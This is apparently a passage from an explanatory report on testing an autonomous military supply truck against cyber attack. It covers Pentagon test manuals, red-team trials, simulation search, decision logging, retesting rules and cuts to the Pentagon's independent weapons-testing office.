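The truck needs both kinds of test. In one, the red team follows a fixed plan for 60 passes, which produces a rate. In the other, the red team changes its methods as it learns, as an enemy would. The formula doesn't apply to this second test because each attack depends on the last.

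### From cooperative search to operational trial

The current American procedure for cyber testing during development is *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. It took effect on 25 February 2026. Earlier guidance had six phases. A webinar notice from DAU, the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, announced that revised guidance would replace them with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, outlined a guidebook with chapters on those steps.

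Planning starts with a working group of testers, engineers and specialists in the vehicle's technology. Its members map the attack surface, identify the functions essential to the mission, and hold a war game in which people playing the enemy face operators, defenders and designers. The truck's threat table would be a good starting point. The manual states that the war game's results should inform later testing but not limit it, which matters because the red team may well think of something the game missed.

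Before any attack, the testers measure how the vehicle normally performs. They may also search it for existing malicious code, since an earlier intruder could distort every later measurement.

In a cooperative search, the builders give the testers the design and help them look for weaknesses. This way of finding flaws takes the least effort, because the testers don't have to work out for themselves what the engineers can explain. The builders then repair what they can, and the testers check that the repairs work and haven't introduced new weaknesses. The results are a poor measure of how often an enemy would succeed, because an enemy wouldn't get this much help.

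In an adversarial trial, the testers imitate the enemy's methods while operators and maintainers try to keep the mission going. The plan has to cover the most likely and the most dangerous enemy actions, and the testers measure whether the system can prevent, detect, contain and recover from an attack in the time the mission allows. The manual also calls for testing with poor and interrupted communications, and with attacks on several weaknesses at once. For example, a convoy might withstand false position data and lost messages separately but fail when both occur together.

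In the operational trial, ordinary soldiers use the vehicle on a realistic mission. The 60 passes should take place in this trial, or in a combined event from which both groups of testers take data. The manual states that testing during development doesn't replace the operational trial, and it requires testers to finish verifying repairs before the last review ahead of the trial.

If testers know that a component will fail, the manual forbids them to leave it out or change the plan for that reason. Without this rule, a programme short of time could easily leave a known weakness untested.

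The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends repeating adversarial tests with varied methods as testers learn more about the system, and acknowledges that their assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. It also recommends a run-time monitor, so that testers can try riskier manoeuvres and recover the vehicle if one goes badly. The truck's testers would have to decide beforehand how to score these rescues. A rescue counts as a success for the design if the monitor is part of the truck that the army will field, but as a failed test run if the monitor exists only on the test range.

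### Searching for failures automatically

Simulation can cover far more situations than night drives can, but even a computer can't try them all. Five conditions, such as truck speed, dust, road curvature, time since the last landmark and the speed of a false position drift, make 100,000 combinations if each takes ten values.

Search software reduces the number of runs needed by concentrating them near the boundary where the truck's behaviour changes. Suppose that in simulation the truck detects a drift of 5 metres per second but accepts one of 0.1. The software tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the range that contains the change, and repeats. Seven runs locate the change to within 0.04 metres per second, which would take more than 120 evenly spaced runs. When several conditions vary, the software can start with scattered runs, estimate where the outcome changes, and choose the next runs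 near there.

The guidebook lists the Range Adversarial Planning Tool for this kind of work and cites a 2017 paper by Mullins and colleagues on delivering such tools for unmanned vehicles to the fleet. That entry gives no results from the tool, but the guidebook explains that the regions a search identifies are good places for real-world tests and that the method requires sufficiently representative simulations.

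At the range, the testers would try the truck at perhaps a dozen points on either side of the boundary. If the real truck behaves differently from the simulated one, they have found an error in the simulator, which matters as much as a flaw in the truck. Redfield raised the practical difficulty of ensuring that a simulated boundary case can be reproduced in the physical world at all. For example, a particular thickness of dust at a particular bend may never occur when the testers need it.

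Because the search software is designed to find failures, 200 failures in 500 simulated runs does not mean the vehicle would fail 40% of the time in service. Engineers also need to sort a long list of failures by pattern. Redfield gives the example of a robot whose front wheel often goes over a cliff edge but whose back wheels never do. Engineers who miss this pattern may fix each cliff separately instead of repairing the whole class of failures.

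### Recording what the vehicle decided

A truck can pass a trial for the wrong reason. For example, it might accept a false position and start to turn off the road, but if a deep rut held its wheels on course, the trackers would still record a success.

The remedy is to record the internal states behind a vehicle's decisions, which testers call cognitive instrumentation. Throughout each pass, the truck would log every sensor reading, its estimated position and the confidence in that estimate, the actions it evaluated, and any check that rejected an input. If the log shows that the truck accepted a false position on 12 of 60 passes but never left the corridor, the upper bound on the diversion rate is still 4.9%, but the navigation check clearly needs work before anyone relies on it on a smoother road.

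Haugh and colleagues explain that the record has to be detailed because testers who have traced an error to perception, reasoning or the choice of action still need to know whether the cause was a coding mistake, an unsuitable algorithm or bad training data. Even if the vehicle reports its own reasons, testers still need measurements to check that those reasons are true. A complete record of a neural network's state is too complex for anyone to understand, but too small a selection may leave out the cause.

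The guidebook adds that building these recorders into a vehicle can be expensive, and that they can produce more data than the testers can handle. The recorder is also a new part connected to everything important. An army should either field the truck with the recorder in place, on a connection that can only carry data out, or remove it and repeat some of the passes.

### What one team found before a flight test

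Armed forces rarely publish what their red teams find, but the guidebook describes a case that Bowers and Thomas reported in 2023, from preparations to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through the compulsory airworthiness and safety reviews, a team of experts used STPA, the safety method behind STPA-Sec, to look for commands that would be unsafe in particular circumstances.

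The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The aircraft's protection against leaving its safe flight limits was inadequate. The neural network could move several flight controls together in potentially hazardous ways. Some procedures for transferring control between the person and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make that handover safe might not have been safe.

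This is good evidence that standard reviews can miss a great deal in a vehicle that a learned program controls. It doesn't show how many of the issues would have caused an accident, because the team changed the procedures before the flights. Nobody attacked the aircraft, but an enemy could use some of the same weaknesses, and a crew that isn't sure who has control is less likely to notice when an intruder takes it. The same analysis would take a few weeks of experts' time and cost far less than 12 nights on a range, so the truck programme should do it first.

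### How a passed test can mislead

Defenders do better when they know an attack is coming. A lead crew that expects the red team on a particular day will check the map every few minutes that day. Hiding the date reduces this effect, as do the passes without an attack. The manual calls for representative operators, maintainers and defenders "as applicable or practicable", which allows a programme to send its best crew. The test report should state who took part and what they had been told.

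Before a test, the vehicle's owner and the red team agree on rules of engagement, including a list of things that the team must not touch. These limits are reasonable, since an attack on the brakes of a loaded truck could kill someone. But readers of the report may assume that the truck resisted everything on the list of threats, so the report should mark each forbidden attack "not tested". Analysts should assume that the attack succeeds until they have evidence from elsewhere.

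Testers can split an attack into stages and test each where it is safe. The Department of War manual allows this, provided the testers gather enough data to judge the system as if everything came from one event. If an attack has four stages and the red team completes each in half its attempts, multiplying the four rates gives an overall success rate of about 6%, but this is correct only if the stages are independent. If the same skilled half of the attackers completes every stage, the overall rate is 50%. Testers can avoid much of this problem by assuming the red team has completed each stage in turn and reporting what it could do from there.

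A simulator can reproduce only the weaknesses that its makers included. Many vehicle simulators give the navigation software a position directly, without modelling the radio signals that the position comes from. In such a simulator, a false position is just another number, and testers can't see how a counterfeit signal takes over a receiver. A simple way to check a simulator is to try an attack that is known to work on the real vehicle. If the attack fails in the simulator, testers can't use the simulator to show that the vehicle resists similar attacks.

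Broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals can mislead aircraft and phones well beyond the test site, so testers generally need official permission and a remote range. They usually feed the signals into the receiver through a cable instead, but this can make a truck look easier to spoof than it is. The cable bypasses the antenna, so the test leaves out any protection a good directional antenna provides. The attacker also doesn't have to align the signal with a moving truck, which is hard to do from the roadside. The army should do most of its spoofing tests by cable, then use its limited time on an outdoor range to find out how much these differences matter.

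### When there is enough evidence

No amount of evidence would show that the truck is secure in general. But the army can settle Redfield's question of how much evidence is enough for the claim in the table above by setting conditions in advance. The convoy must complete its 60 passes without losing control, the red team's free search must find no route that takes fewer resources than the commander is willing to accept, and the programme must have a written list of forbidden and untested attacks. Someone with the authority to refuse then accepts the remaining risk. The guidebook similarly advises programmes to document their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. Otherwise, it is easy to decide after a failure that it was tolerable.

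Redfield also asked the harder question of how to design tests so that passing them indicates a more general capability. Sixty clean passes on one road are evidence mainly about that road, particularly if the developers have practised there. The army could choose 20 roads from the region where it expects to operate, give the developers ten of them, and run the test on the other ten. A clean result would then be some evidence about similar desert roads that nobody has tried, but very little about forests.

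According to the guidebook, complete testing before fielding is often impossible, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. The guidebook therefore recommends that testing continue in service, using data from every mission and red teams that attack fielded vehicles. Ordinary missions can provide far more driving than any test range. The illustrative 4,800 truck journeys a year are plenty to measure how often trucks leave the route by accident, but not to measure resistance to attack, because nobody knows how many of those journeys included an attempted attack.

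### When to test again

A test result applies to the vehicle, enemy and mission tested, and all three change. Redfield's slides contrast industrial robots, which work in steady surroundings and are never modified, with military robots, which work in highly variable surroundings, are occasionally modified and can make catastrophic mistakes. The manual lists many changes that call for a new assessment, including software releases, new components, new attack methods and changes in the mission. For the truck, that list might lead to the following schedule.

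| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Software release | New convoy-following code | Automated tests and the simulated search; the 60 passes if the code affects navigation, orders or the monitor |
| Retrained perception | A camera model trained on new footage | Sensor attacks, accident passes and the 60 passes |
| New part | A radio from another supplier | Cooperative search of the radio and everything it can reach |
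| New enemy knowledge | The enemy captures an intact truck | The red team's free search, with the same knowledge |
| New mission | Convoys move to a forest road | The analysis of unsafe commands, then the passes on the new road |
| Connected system | An upgrade to the supply-scheduling network | Attacks that start from that network |

The fourth row describes a change outside the truck. An army that retests only when its engineers alter something would miss this change, which may matter more than any software release.

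If the maker issues an update every month, the army can't spend 12 nights testing each one. Separating programs from one another partly answers Redfield's question about patches, because the army then has less verification to repeat. If a trusted kernel blocks the camera software from accessing the brakes, a camera patch can't give it access, and the army can keep its evidence about direct attacks on the brakes. But the patch can change what the truck detects, so the evidence about its driving no longer holds.

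An urgent repair shouldn't wait for 60 passes either. If an enemy is already exploiting a flaw, fielding a lightly tested patch on a few trucks is probably safer than leaving every truck vulnerable. But the commander should know that the old failure rate no longer applies to those trucks.

### Who decides whether the vehicle passed

The manual requires test teams to be independent of the system's developers, who may be reluctant to break their own work. Weaknesses that the testers find may still go unfixed, because the programme manager decides what to do about them and usually wants to deliver the vehicle on time.

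In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation provides an outside check on major weapons. Congress created it in 1983, after failures in testing weapons such as the M16 rifle, to report directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff and ended its contractor support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that his order described some of the office's work as redundant and not required by law. Former officials told the magazine that the cuts might get weapons to troops sooner but risked the loss of independent oversight. Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do the work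 the law requires, according to CBS News.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the national audit office, GAO, examines the effects of the staff cuts. The civilian posts it lists add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The senator's letter cites the same audit for a starting figure of 126, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 posts, which fits the higher figure. For unmanned vehicles, the breakdown matters more than the total. The cyber assessment programme fell from ten posts to five, then recovered to nine. The land warfare group, which would presumably oversee a resupply truck, fell from 19 posts to four and has recovered only to five.

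The number of weapon programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO notes that several factors contributed. The office does not oversee most programmes on a faster purchasing route. In February 2026, its list included 15 of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), out of roughly 110 by the count in the letter. An army that wants driverless trucks quickly might well choose that route.

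Outsiders can also see less of the results. DOT&E completed its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. By 31 July, all its unclassified annual reports were gone from its website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Members of Congress have demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon has a reasonable case for withholding details that would help an enemy, such as how a red team got into a vehicle, but that case doesn't cover whole reports it had already cleared for publication.

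The audit measures the office's capacity, and it is too early to tell how many faults will reach the troops as a result. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, so some of the capacity may return. Meanwhile, a programme can voluntarily preserve some independence. Before the first pass, it can give the written claim, the stopping rule and the list of forbidden attacks to an outsider, such as another service's test agency. The range can then send its tracking data directly to that agency, so that the programme can't leave out a pass on which a truck left the road.
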